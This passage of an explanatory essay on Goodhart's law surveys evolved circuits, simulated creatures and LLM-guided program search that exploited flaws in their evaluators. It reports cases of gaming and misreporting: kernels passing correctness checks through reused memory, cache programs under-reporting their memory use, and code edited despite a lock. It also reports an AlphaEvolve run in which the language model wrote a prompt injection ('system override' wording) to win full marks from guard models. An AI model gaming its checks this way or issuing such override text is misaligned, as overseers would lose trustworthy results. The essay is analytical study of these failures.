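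*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) instead uses several predictors and penalises the policy where they disagree. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested the released version of this system for a four-legged robot. Disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it badly understated the size of the errors. The true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. The five predictors share most of one network, and an error they all make produces no disagreement, just as the twitching gait's error produces no simulation optimisation bias.

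Better predictions did not reliably produce better policies either. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained them briefly on data from a hand-built physics simulation of the robot. All 18 then predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed when tested in the simulation. Singh used no physical robot, and a policy that falls over has not necessarily exploited anything. In a secondary test, Singh ran the original developers' walking policy inside each model. This check was more useful, and ranked the models well by the policies they later produced.

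## Evolved programs that exploited numerical and memory errors in their evaluators

Evolutionary search can also produce computer programs. Changing random characters in a program nearly always breaks it, so recent systems have a large language model propose the changes. Another program, the evaluator, then runs and scores each new version. Evaluators have flaws like those in Thompson's integrator and Sims's physics code, and evolved programs have exploited them.

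### How program search works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a population of programs and puts some of the better ones into a prompt, along with advice from the user. A language model writes modified versions, the evaluator scores them, and the best of these go into later prompts.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and found a better one for several.

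They mostly used a "search mode", in which the evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object and is scored on the best one it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Either this inner search or the outer search for better programs could come across a flaw in the scoring.

Once one program exploits a flaw, the exploit can spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless.

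### Straight lines through impossible graphs

One of the 67 problems concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. The goal is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can have if it has a given share ρ of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, a curve made up of separate arcs, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaEvolve could reconstruct it.

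Each candidate supplied 100 lists of numbers, and each list defined a graph (strictly, the limit of a series of ever larger graphs). The evaluator calculated the edge and triangle densities of all 100, plotted them, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, and lower scores were better.

AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible. The graphs were presumably valid, but the straight lines joining their points could fall below the true curve, because each of its arcs bulges above the line between its ends. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, and one with two thirds must have a triangle density of at least 2/9 (0.222). Halfway between, at an edge density of ρ = 7/12, the straight line gives 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of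 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

The mistake was in the geometry, so more precise arithmetic would not have helped. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with bounds that hold for all graphs. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left from each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area under all of these lines. With only the two points in the example, the value at 7/12 rises from 0.111 to 0.222. The new score can overstate the true area but cannot understate it, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

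### Irregular functions and crowded vertices

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was about a function f on the real line. Each shift t between 0 and 1 gives a ratio, which is the integral of f(x)f(x + t) over x divided by the square of the integral of |f|. The problem is to find how large the smallest of these ratios can be, and earlier work had put the answer between 0.37 and 0.411.

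The language model could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every attempt eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. The paper doesn't describe these functions, but a hypothetical example shows how numerical integration can fail. If the evaluator samples a function at intervals of 0.01, a spike only 0.0001 wide adds about 100 times its real area to the estimate if it falls on a sampling point, and nothing otherwise. If the evaluator sampled the product and the divisor at different points, a function with spikes only at the points used for the product could get almost any score. Sims's Euler integrator had a related weakness, since it ignored changes within a time step.

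Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps. The integrals of such functions are finite sums, which a computer can evaluate without sampling. The integral of the product varies linearly with the shift t between whole-step shifts, so the evaluator needs to check only those shifts and the two ends of the range. On closely related problems, AlphaEvolve used step functions to improve several known bounds. In one case, it used a function of 50,000 steps to raise the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961.

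In another problem, the exploitable flaw was the evaluator's tolerance for small errors. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A computer looking for a counterexample has to accept distances that are only nearly equal, because rounding makes exact equality rare. If four vertices are close together, they are all at nearly the same distance from any vertex far away, and a fixed tolerance would accept those distances as equal. Tao used this problem as an example of how good AlphaEvolve is at finding exploits in verification code, in a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*.

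The paper's version of the score divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the vertices makes the score worse. With this version, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

None of these three remedies relied on exact arithmetic, although Georgiev and colleagues used it elsewhere as a precaution. For some problems about functions that must not change sign beyond a certain point, they wrote a fast checker that used rounded numbers, which could hide a shallow dip below zero, and a slower one that used exact fractions. They call the fast checker "leaky" but report no specific exploit of it. For a problem that counts how often points lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and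 lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but ruled out some legitimate arrangements.

They also suggest using Arb, a software library for interval arithmetic, to certify arrangements of points on a sphere that AlphaEvolve had found to within an error of 10⁻⁸, but leave this to future work. Interval arithmetic carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every step of a calculation.

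The impossible scores for the triangle and integral problems were easy to notice because mathematicians had already proved limits on the answers. If no such limit is known, a small exploit could look like a new record.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. The system translated an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and then evolved faster versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted Sakana's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

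Outside users soon tested the published kernels and could not reproduce the results. In its correction, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked a user called main_horse for identifying the problem. The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article that first reported the claim, includes a later update saying that third-party analysis had failed to verify the speed-ups.

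Sakana's short statement doesn't explain the exploit, but one of this kind could work through reused memory. Suppose the evaluator runs the PyTorch version to get the correct answer, then frees the memory holding it without erasing the contents. The new kernel requests memory for its output and receives the same block. If it writes nothing there, the evaluator finds the correct answer in the block and passes the kernel. The kernel also appears extremely fast because it has done almost no work.

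Such a kernel would resemble Layzell's radio receivers, whose output signal came from a PC. It would be useless outside the test, where no other program has left the right answer in memory, so it could not plausibly be what Sakana wanted.

Sakana published a more cautious account in September. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some exploits had produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

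These figures come from a new run, so they don't show how much of the February claim was real. Some improvements on the excluded tasks may also have been genuine. But the paper's best results on a stricter benchmark, about 2.5 times PyTorch's speed, are far below the original range of 10 to 100 times.

Some KernelBench tasks had needlessly slow reference code. In others, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them, or they hardly changed when the random inputs did. If every correct output is smaller than the permitted error, a kernel can pass by returning zeros.

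### Cases since late 2025

Kernel benchmarks continue to have such problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of a version of KernelBench with a corrected baseline and hidden tests. In the audit, two language models independently compared each kernel's code with the reference code. The audit still found six confirmed exploits.

The company Wafer describes a kernel that requested more of a chip's fast shared memory than was available, then read whatever data was at the addresses beyond the limit. Its result depended on what the hardware had been doing beforehand, as with the evolved oscillators that needed a charge left behind by one particular switching sequence. Wafer caught the kernel by running it repeatedly and checking whether the outputs were identical to the last bit.

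Two other cases involve caches, which store data for reuse and discard some of it when they fill up. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for the cache in which a language model stores its working data on earlier text. Each program returned a list of entries to keep, but the evaluator didn't check that the list's length matched the cache's budget. One evolved program exploited this, presumably by keeping too many entries. The researchers added the check and reran the test.

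*Vulcan* (2025) had a language model write 50 programs, each a rule for managing a more conventional cache. Each program had to report how much extra memory it used for its own records, and the evaluator used this figure without checking it. The programs consistently reported too little. Their measured improvement over a simple first-in, first-out rule was 3 to 5.1 per cent, but part of that improvement came from the false reports.

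### What the language model knows about the evaluator

Mutation in a genetic algorithm uses no information about the task. The program that flipped the bits in Thompson's circuits had no information about the chip or the tones, so an exploit could develop only by chance and selection. A language model's proposals depend on its prompt, which may contain a description of the task, earlier programs with their scores, and sometimes the evaluator's code. The model could in principle identify a flaw and write a complete exploit in one step, before selection has rewarded any part of it.

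There is good evidence that a model can reason about its evaluator's code. In one test, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to stack blocks so that the top one hung as far as possible over the edge of a table. In its notes, the language model worked through the scoring function's conditions, including the tiny margin for rounding errors. It used this knowledge to comply, keeping the stack's centre of gravity inside the edge by twice that margin so that the program would pass. Another condition allowed an equally tiny violation that would have slightly increased the overhang, but the published solution didn't use it.

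The clearest evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from a logic puzzle in the same paper. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and each door has a guard. The angel always tells the truth, the devil always lies, and the third guard tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve evolved programs to play the game, and the evaluator used cheap language models as the guards. A program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

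AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that should always win $110. It asks a guard what the guard would say if asked where the prize is, which makes even a liar give the right answer. But the cheap models got confused by the nested question, and the strategy averaged only $83. AlphaEvolve then tried other wordings:

| What the question told or asked the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| What it would say if asked about the prize | $83 |
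| The same, in clearer wording | $93 to $94 |
| To check the prize's location as an objective fact | $96 |
| To answer as if it were the angel | $98 |
| That a system error required it to act as the angel | $103 |
| That a system override had suspended its personality | $110 |

After the clearer wordings fell short, the language model wrote notes proposing a prompt injection (text that makes another model disregard its instructions) to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The evaluator, which had marked down a correct strategy, gave the resulting question full marks, even though it would not work in the puzzle as written because the devil would ignore the override and lie.

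A model's notes are not a complete record of how it arrives at a proposal, but here the model named the attack in its notes and the later questions carried it out. This case is also relevant to adversarial Goodhart, which requires a second agent with its own goals. However, the test was unusual because the guards were language models and the model writing the programs knew this, so it is weaker evidence about whether models recognise flaws in numerical code.

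In the triangle problem, the researchers told the model only to produce lists of numbers and did not name the problem. The model might still have inferred something from the scores. In a similar blind test on prime numbers, AlphaEvolve identified a standard function from number theory as relevant. But the exploit didn't require this kind of inference, since an ordinary numerical search could have moved the points towards the ends of the arcs just by optimising the score.

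The model could also have produced the false memory reports in *Vulcan* without knowing about the evaluator's weakness. They appeared in all 50 programs, apparently including the first ones, so selection probably did not produce them. The model may have made the same careless mistake each time. In the other cache experiment, a later program changed code that was supposed to be locked, but the search software did not enforce the lock and its default prompt did not mention it. The model may not have known it was breaking a rule.

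A search can also miss the real goal even when the model is told what it is. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on square grids of any size, but scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect-square side lengths, but one of its programs gave inconsistent results for other sizes.

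Sakana's correction describes what the AI CUDA Engineer exploited but not how it came to do so. A model might have understood the flaw and written a kernel to exploit it, or it might have written a faulty kernel that happened to pass and scored highly for its speed.

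## What closed the channels: varied conditions, added noise and checks against reality

A fix can show what went wrong even when nobody understands the exploit. If circuits stop depending on one chip once the search scores them on several, the problem was scoring them on only one, regardless of which stray capacitance they had been using. Thompson suggested this kind of fix in the paper that introduced the tone circuit.

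### Scoring on several chips

Thompson planned to use about ten nominally identical chips, taken from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. He wanted to hold them at different temperatures with Peltier heat pumps, which heat or cool using an electric current, and to run them over a range of supply voltages. Each candidate's score would depend on how it performed under all of these conditions. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

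Thompson was not sure this would succeed, because no set of ten chips can cover every combination of conditions. But the population had needed only 100 generations to adapt to a new region of the chip, and Thompson thought the right set-up could make it easier for evolution to generalise than to specialise.

A follow-up experiment further evolved the final population of the original run on five chips. These chips were at the extremes of seven conditions that Thompson had listed as things that might vary in use: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, surrounding electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. That is a good result for so few chips, since seven conditions with two extremes each give 128 combinations.

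Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, went back to the tone task and changed more of the set-up. They supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which each cell could use or ignore. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides about the experiment, give the details of the search. It kept one circuit at a time instead of a population of 50, made three random changes to it, and undid them if the score fell. Four chips tested each circuit at once. The score on chip c was

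E_c = (1/2T) × | sum of the 1 kHz readings − sum of the 10 kHz readings | − P_c

where T is the number of tones and P_c is a penalty for an output that keeps changing during a tone. The first change is free, presumably because the output has to switch when a new tone begins. The fitness was the lowest of the four scores.

Taking the lowest score instead of the average penalizes a circuit that fails on even one chip. A circuit that scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth has the same average, 0.75, as a circuit that scores 0.75 on all four, but its lowest score is 0 rather than 0.75.

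The penalty closed a smaller gap in the original test. A 50-nanosecond spike changes the average voltage over half a second by one part in ten million, but Thompson's integrator was accurate to only 16 bits, or about one part in 65,000. Selection could not act on rare spikes that short, so they could persist even though they might disrupt any equipment the circuit was driving. The new score counted every change of output, however short.

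The resulting circuit used the clock and worked almost perfectly, even when the temperature varied. When Thompson and Layzell put the design into a digital simulator, it behaved exactly like the real circuit, whereas the 1996 circuit had never worked in simulation. So the new circuit did not need any analogue effect that a digital model leaves out. The design was still odd, full of transient signals that a human designer would have suppressed, and Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are properly digital but outside the range of human digital design. Silva and Floriano say that nobody can explain exactly why it works. That may be true, but a circuit that runs in a standard simulator is far easier to study than its predecessor.

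The robust circuit depended on an external clock. The original had worked without one, which was the most surprising thing about it. The clock also makes the experiment hard to interpret, because it keeps nearly the same time on every chip and so might account for much of the robustness by itself. The follow-up on five chips apparently included no clock, so it is better evidence for the effect of varied conditions, but its results were less complete.

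### Channels that work on every chip

Testing on more chips helps only if the exploit works better on some chips than on others. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved on FPGAs to hit a target frequency. Like Layzell's oscillators, they were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. They also met the fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic, running at a multiple of the target frequency that the test could not distinguish from the target itself.

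Suppose, for example, that the test samples the output in the middle of each quarter of the target's cycle. A square wave at the target frequency then reads high, high, low, low, and so does one three times as fast. The faster wave would produce the same readings on any chip at any temperature, so it would get full marks on all ten chips in a ten-chip rig. Sampling at random moments would quickly reveal the difference.

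Other groups closed channels by comparing simulation with hardware or by restricting the designs. Adrian Stoica and colleagues found that circuits that worked on the chip sometimes failed in software, so they began testing some circuits of each generation on hardware and the rest in simulation. A lineage had to do well in both to survive. At the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, researchers used a logic simulator to evolve circuits for a chip that wore out after about 10,000 reprogrammings. They banned feedback connections, which excluded any circuit that might depend on the exact timing of its gates. The resulting circuits behaved the same way on the chip as in simulation, but the ban also excluded the features that made Thompson's circuits interesting.

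### Noise in the simulator

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a careful simulation with the right amount of noise could stand in for a real robot. They used the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and set the simulation's parameters from measurements. They evolved neural-network controllers to avoid obstacles and to seek light in simulations with no noise, the measured level of noise, or twice that level. Then they ran the controllers on the real robot.

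Behaviour carried over to the real robot best when the simulation used the measured level of noise. Without noise, a controller can rely on a sensor giving exactly the same reading every time, which no real sensor does. Doubling the noise also caused trouble, because a search can exploit noise like any other feature of the simulation. A controller might, for instance, rely on a random jolt to free the robot from a corner, but the real robot lacks that noise.

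*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* repeats earlier advice from this line of research to base the simulation on data from a real robot, add noise to both sensors and motors, and calibrate the result against the robot. All three steps take laboratory time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, looked for a quicker way. An evolutionary run may need hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and at 30 seconds each, 100,000 of them would take a real robot five weeks. A simulator accurate enough to replace the robot may be slow to run and take even longer to build.

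Jakobi's answer, the minimal simulation, accurately models only the few real-world features that the desired behaviour needs, called the base set. Everything else in the program is an implementation aspect, included only because the simulation has to do something at that point. The program varies these aspects at random from trial to trial, so that controllers that rely on them do badly. It also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors in the model. In one test, a Khepera robot had to pass a lamp in a corridor and then turn towards the lamp's side at a T-junction. This task depends on the walls and the lamp, but not on the exact reading of a sensor at an awkward angle to a corner.

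How unreliable does a feature have to be? Suppose a simulator contains an artefact that is present in half the trials. The scores here are invented:

| Controller | With the artefact | Without it | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the artefact | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Detects it and switches method | 100 | 70 | 85 | 70 |

The first controller loses to the second. But if the artefact were missing from only one trial in five, the first would average 80 and win. Thompson and Layzell avoided this dependence on the proportions by taking the worst score. The third controller has the highest average. It is harmless as long as it correctly detects that the artefact is missing in reality, where it would then do as well as the second.

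Adding noise to hide small exploits also hides small steps towards the goal, unless the designer runs more trials. If single trials vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 200 trials of each of two candidates to bring the standard error of their difference down to 1 point. Thompson's search depended on small improvements, and he wrote that evaluations should be just accurate enough to keep noise from swamping them. Thompson and colleagues had already warned that robustness can increase the number of trials needed, although they thought noise could also help evolution.

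Variation does not always produce a general solution, either. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved circuits to multiply three-bit numbers, scoring them on only part of the table of correct answers. They drew a new random part every generation, which should have made it useless to memorise any one part, but general multipliers still did not evolve. Their circuits for square roots did better with missing cases, as long as those cases affected only the least significant digits.

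### A few tests on the real robot

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a different approach, which they published in full in 2013. They assumed that some of a simulator's predictions are good and others bad, and that the controllers that score highest in simulation often do so because of the bad ones. Their transferability approach therefore searches for controllers that do well on both the score in simulation and an estimate of how closely the real robot would match its simulated behaviour.

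The estimate comes from occasional real tests. The program picks a controller whose simulated behaviour differs from those it has already tried, runs it on the robot, and records the disparity between the simulated and real behaviour. A simple statistical model then predicts the disparity for each untested controller from how similar its behaviour is to that of the tested ones. New tests improve the model as the search goes on. The search ends with a set of controllers that trade off a high simulated score against a small predicted disparity, and the researchers can choose one that is good enough on both.

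They tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot with eight motors that had to walk. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well. Thompson's run, which used no simulator, needed 250,000 physical tests.

The designer doesn't have to know what is wrong with the simulator. If twitching gaits fail on the robot, the model predicts that similar gaits will fail too, whether the cause is the integrator, the friction or a loose screw. But ten tests can provide little information about a kind of behaviour that none of them sampled, and the search can exploit the prediction itself, since it is also a score. The method also tends to discard useful surprises, because a gait that worked better on the robot than in simulation, thanks to a real effect the simulator left out, would usually score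 too low to survive.

In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) drew a broader lesson from this work, arguing that simulators should estimate their confidence in each predicted score so that a search can avoid behaviours they simulate badly. The disagreement penalties in recent world models are attempts to do this.

### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers now use a closely related method to Jakobi's, called domain randomisation. The simulator draws masses, friction, delays, lighting or textures at random for each episode, in the hope that the real robot will be just one more variation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, and it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres on real objects. OpenAI trained its 2019 robot hand with an automatic version that widened the ranges whenever the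 policy performed well on the current ones. The hand solved a Rubik's cube 60 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent for the hardest scrambles.

Jakobi randomised features mainly to stop controllers from using them. Domain randomisation more often varies features that the policy needs, such as friction, when nobody knows their exact values. Muratore and colleagues' ball-balancing and pole-balancing policies benefited from this approach. However, randomising values does not add physical effects that the simulator's equations leave out.

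The water model for ETH Zurich's robotic fish gave a small, fast flutter as much thrust as a long, slow stroke. Randomizing the constant that scales this thrust would make the policy robust to errors in the constant. It would not remove the flutter, because the thrust from both movements would change by the same factor in every episode and training would still not favor the long stroke.

By 2025, domain randomisation was a standard part of training robots in simulation, and researchers mostly complained about its price. Tairan He and colleagues, who trained humanoid robots that year to copy athletic movements, wrote that it tends to produce overly conservative policies that sacrifice agility. They recorded the real robot's movements and trained a correction to the simulator instead. Other projects from 2026 also went beyond random variation, as with the cap on the fish's tail beat and the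 retrained world models of WoVR and Kieto. (Turning up the temperature of a world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, is nearer to Jakobi's noise.)

### Garrabrant's remedies

Garrabrant's original list of the four categories included advice for each. Some of that advice closely matches the repairs that worked, and some hardly matches them at all.

For regressional effects, Garrabrant recommends a proxy more tightly correlated with the goal. Nearly every successful repair here produced a better proxy in some sense, including Thompson's calibration constants, Sims's new integrator and the score based on the worst of four chips. Correlation would still have been a poor guide to finding these repairs. None of the 50 random circuits in Thompson's first generation could distinguish the tones, so scoring them on ten chips would have been about as uninformative as scoring them on one. The difference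 between the two scores would appear only after a search had produced circuits that work on one chip, which is too late to prevent the problem.

Garrabrant also suggests using a second proxy with independent errors to find out how good the winner really is. Thompson did this by moving the finished circuit to another part of the chip, and Kieto did it with 600 fresh games. This check detects an exploit but doesn't prevent one. Koos and colleagues, like Stoica's group, also let the second measure influence selection. That is more useful during the search, but the search then optimises the second measure too, so a reliable estimate of the result requires a third measure.

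The advice for extremal effects is to accept a high score, but not one so high that it falls outside familiar conditions. Kieto's anchor and the cap on the fish's tail beat both did this successfully. The same advice would have done little for the older circuits. Thompson's useless wires got their small scores near the start of the search, before any circuit could do the task. Layzell's receivers had erratic frequencies and weaker outputs than the proper oscillators, so a rule that preferred good scores to the very best might well have picked more receivers.

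To avoid causal Goodhart effects, one should choose among worlds by their proxy values instead of acting to raise the proxy. Garrabrant's example of a safe case is choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice does not change how an algorithm performs. The experimenters were already doing almost exactly this when the exploits appeared, so none of the repairs involved switching from intervention to selection.

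Garrabrant mentions keeping the proxy secret from adversaries, but has little confidence that this would work against a very capable one. Secrecy makes no difference to Thompson's 1,800-bit strings, which had no access to the formula that scored them. Thompson did shuffle the order of the tones for every test, but this worked by making a fixed sequence of outputs useless, not by concealing anything. Secrecy makes more sense when a language model writes the candidates, since its prompt may include the evaluator's code. Even then, the audit of *KernelBench-Verified* found six exploits despite hidden tests.

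### Conditions nobody listed

Experimenters can deliberately vary only the conditions they think of. Thompson drew up his list of seven conditions after he had already seen a circuit depend on several of them. Layzell guarded against mains hum but not against radio noise from the PCs.

OpenAI's robot hand is the best evidence that the limit is not absolute. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances, but the hand still made progress with the cube, though it performed less well than usual. Varying some conditions broadly in training can evidently help with others, at least when they disturb the hand in similar ways. A glove, for example, changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and training had covered many values of friction.

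Real-world testing is the other way to include conditions that nobody has listed. It exposes a candidate to all the real physics, but selection can penalise dependence on a condition only if that condition changes during the tests. The temperature changed during Thompson's run, and the final circuit worked despite the changes. But a PC was on during all of Layzell's tests, so selection could not penalise a circuit that needed a computer's radio noise.

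## Which of the four categories fits

The radio noise in Layzell's laboratory was an additional cause of the score that had been ignored. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, if a regulator only selects on the metric, such a cause leads to regressional or extremal effects, but not causal ones. If an agent changes the ignored cause to raise the metric, as in the normal cobra effect, they call the result a form of causal Goodhart and list it in the adversarial category.

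The two treatments are consistent, because someone acts on the cause only in the cobra effect. But together they allow the same physical exploit to fall under any of the four categories. Suppose a hospital sends home every patient with a normal temperature, and some of them have taken a drug that lowers the fever without curing the infection. The drug has the same effect on the thermometer whatever the reason for taking it, but the category depends on that reason. If a doctor gave them the drug to improve the readings, the failure is causal. If they took it for a headache, the hospital has selected on a metric with an ignored cause, and the failure is regressional or extremal. If they took it to be sent home, it is a cobra effect.

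An evolved exploit's category therefore depends on whether evolutionary search counts as selection or intervention, and on whether a circuit or creature can act in the sense that the patients do.

### Does evolution select or intervene?

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on two meanings of "optimisation", describes a selection process as one that can try any option and gets feedback on each. An option's quality does not depend on what the process tried before, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and cannot go back. The essay counts natural selection as a selection process, as do Manheim and Garrabrant in a footnote on evolution.

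The other view has some merit. To test a candidate, Thompson's computer wrote 1,800 bits into the chip's memory. That sets a variable from outside, and an intervention does not have to be made by a person. Mutation also produces strings that nobody would otherwise have come across.

However, setting the string does not break the link between score and goal, because the string is a cause of both. Together with the chip and the room, it determines how the circuit behaves, and therefore what the circuit scores and how well it meets the goal. A given string produces the same behavior whether it came from a mutation, a random number generator or an engineer. By contrast, a barometer stops predicting storms once someone forces the mercury down.

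Among the causal failures, the closest match is the one in which a regulator sets a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Setting that cause to one value weakens the correlation between metric and goal, because only the error terms still vary. Evolutionary search, however, keeps comparing strings that differ.

Garrabrant's original list of the categories includes a test for causal Goodhart. Unlike the other three types, it goes away if one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of bringing the high value about. Suppose one loaded random circuits into Layzell's motherboard and kept only the high scorers. With enough circuits, some of those kept would be radio receivers, and their output would be no better than the evolved receiver's. Similarly, a random creature that happened to twitch would still gain free energy, and a random kernel that wrote nothing would still pass if the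 right answer was in its memory. The exploits still occur under sampling, so by this test they are not causal.

A search can also intervene by accident, when one test changes the conditions of the next. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an example from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target outputs stored in text files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and without those files, the scoring code gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs.

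The program that deleted the files would pass the sampling test as easily as the receivers do, since it would also have scored perfectly in a fresh test. Its peers would fail the sampling test, because they scored well only because an earlier candidate had changed the test, and with fresh files they would have gone back to failing. In *Non Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim reserves the causal category for cases like this, where an action changes the causal structure itself. A regulator who merely has the wrong causal model gets regressional or extremal effects.

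None of the circuits or simulated creatures is known to have changed the test for later candidates in this way. Kieto's game project comes closer, because the policy's games became training data for the next version of the world model. The policy's behaviour could therefore affect how the model scored later policies. Kieto's results do not show whether this contributed to the collapse.

### Controllers that act during a test

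*Selection vs Control* notes that a search can also produce a controller. A creature's network moves its joints at every time step, and each movement affects what the creature can do next. A run of Sims's program therefore selected among genomes, and within each ten-second trial the creature acted as a controller.

This is the best argument for the causal category. The twitching swimmers raised their score by repeatedly acting on the simulator's state. Within the trial, that looks a lot like giving a patient the fever drug, because both act on something that changes the reading but not the goal. The controllers that Ha and Schmidhuber trained also acted on their test, by steering the world model into states where the monsters didn't shoot.

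Sims's rigid towers only fell, and some of Krcah's did not move at all. Their scores came from their shape. If the twitchers are causal cases and the towers are not, the category depends on whether the exploit needed a muscle, which seems an odd criterion.

The better reply is that Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart by what the regulator does. Sims was the regulator, and he only chose among genomes. For him, the twitch was a step between genome and score, just as the fall was for a tower. If we treat the creature as the regulator instead, it is hard to say what failed, because the creature did not have Sims's goal and so was not using distance as a proxy for anything.

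### Flaws of design and flaws of implementation

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar matched the Goodhart categories to the stages at which a specification can go wrong. They counted the agent's actions instead, so a failure is causal when the agent intervenes to raise its measured reward in a way that does not affect the true objective.

A designer has a wish and states an objective, and then someone turns it into code. Krakovna and Kumar classify gaps between the wish and the stated objective, which include specification gaming, as regressional or extremal. Their example is a boat in a racing game that keeps circling to hit the same reward blocks instead of following the track. They call this a regime change because the scoring rule is applied to behaviour far from what it was designed for. Gaps between the stated objective and the code are causal, since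 an agent can exploit a bug to change the reward by a route that bypasses the true objective.

Some of the simulated creatures fit this mapping easily. The towers are extremal, because the stated objective, average speed along the ground, counted falling. The bug that threw jumping creatures into the air when two of their corners touched is causal, because no stated objective included it.

The swimmers are harder to place because two accurate descriptions of the same code put them in different categories. If the design was to simulate Newton's laws, then Euler's method was an implementation of it and its errors were implementation flaws, which makes the exploit causal. If the design was to simulate with Euler's method at this step length, the code implemented it correctly, and the exploit is extremal because the method was accurate for ordinary movement but inaccurate for very fast movement.

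*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an even neater example, Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the program to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. This is clearly an implementation flaw, but it is also a regime change with an exact boundary, since the recorded force follows the real one only up to the largest number the program can store.

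So a physics bug can be both causal and extremal. I think this is because Krakovna and Kumar classify by where the flaw is, while Manheim and Garrabrant classify by how the optimisation reached it. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where adversarial Goodhart fits in their scheme, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any stage.

### Extreme designs with ordinary scores

If we treat evolution as a form of selection, the extremal category is the obvious candidate. Thompson's circuit worked in a way that no digital model describes. Sims's swimmers moved too fast for the integrator to simulate accurately, and controllers trained in world models probably reached states unlike any in the recordings. In each case, selection led the search into a region where nobody had checked that the score measured what it was supposed to measure.

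A lens system that Gagné and colleagues evolved is a clear example. It met every formal requirement and beat two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

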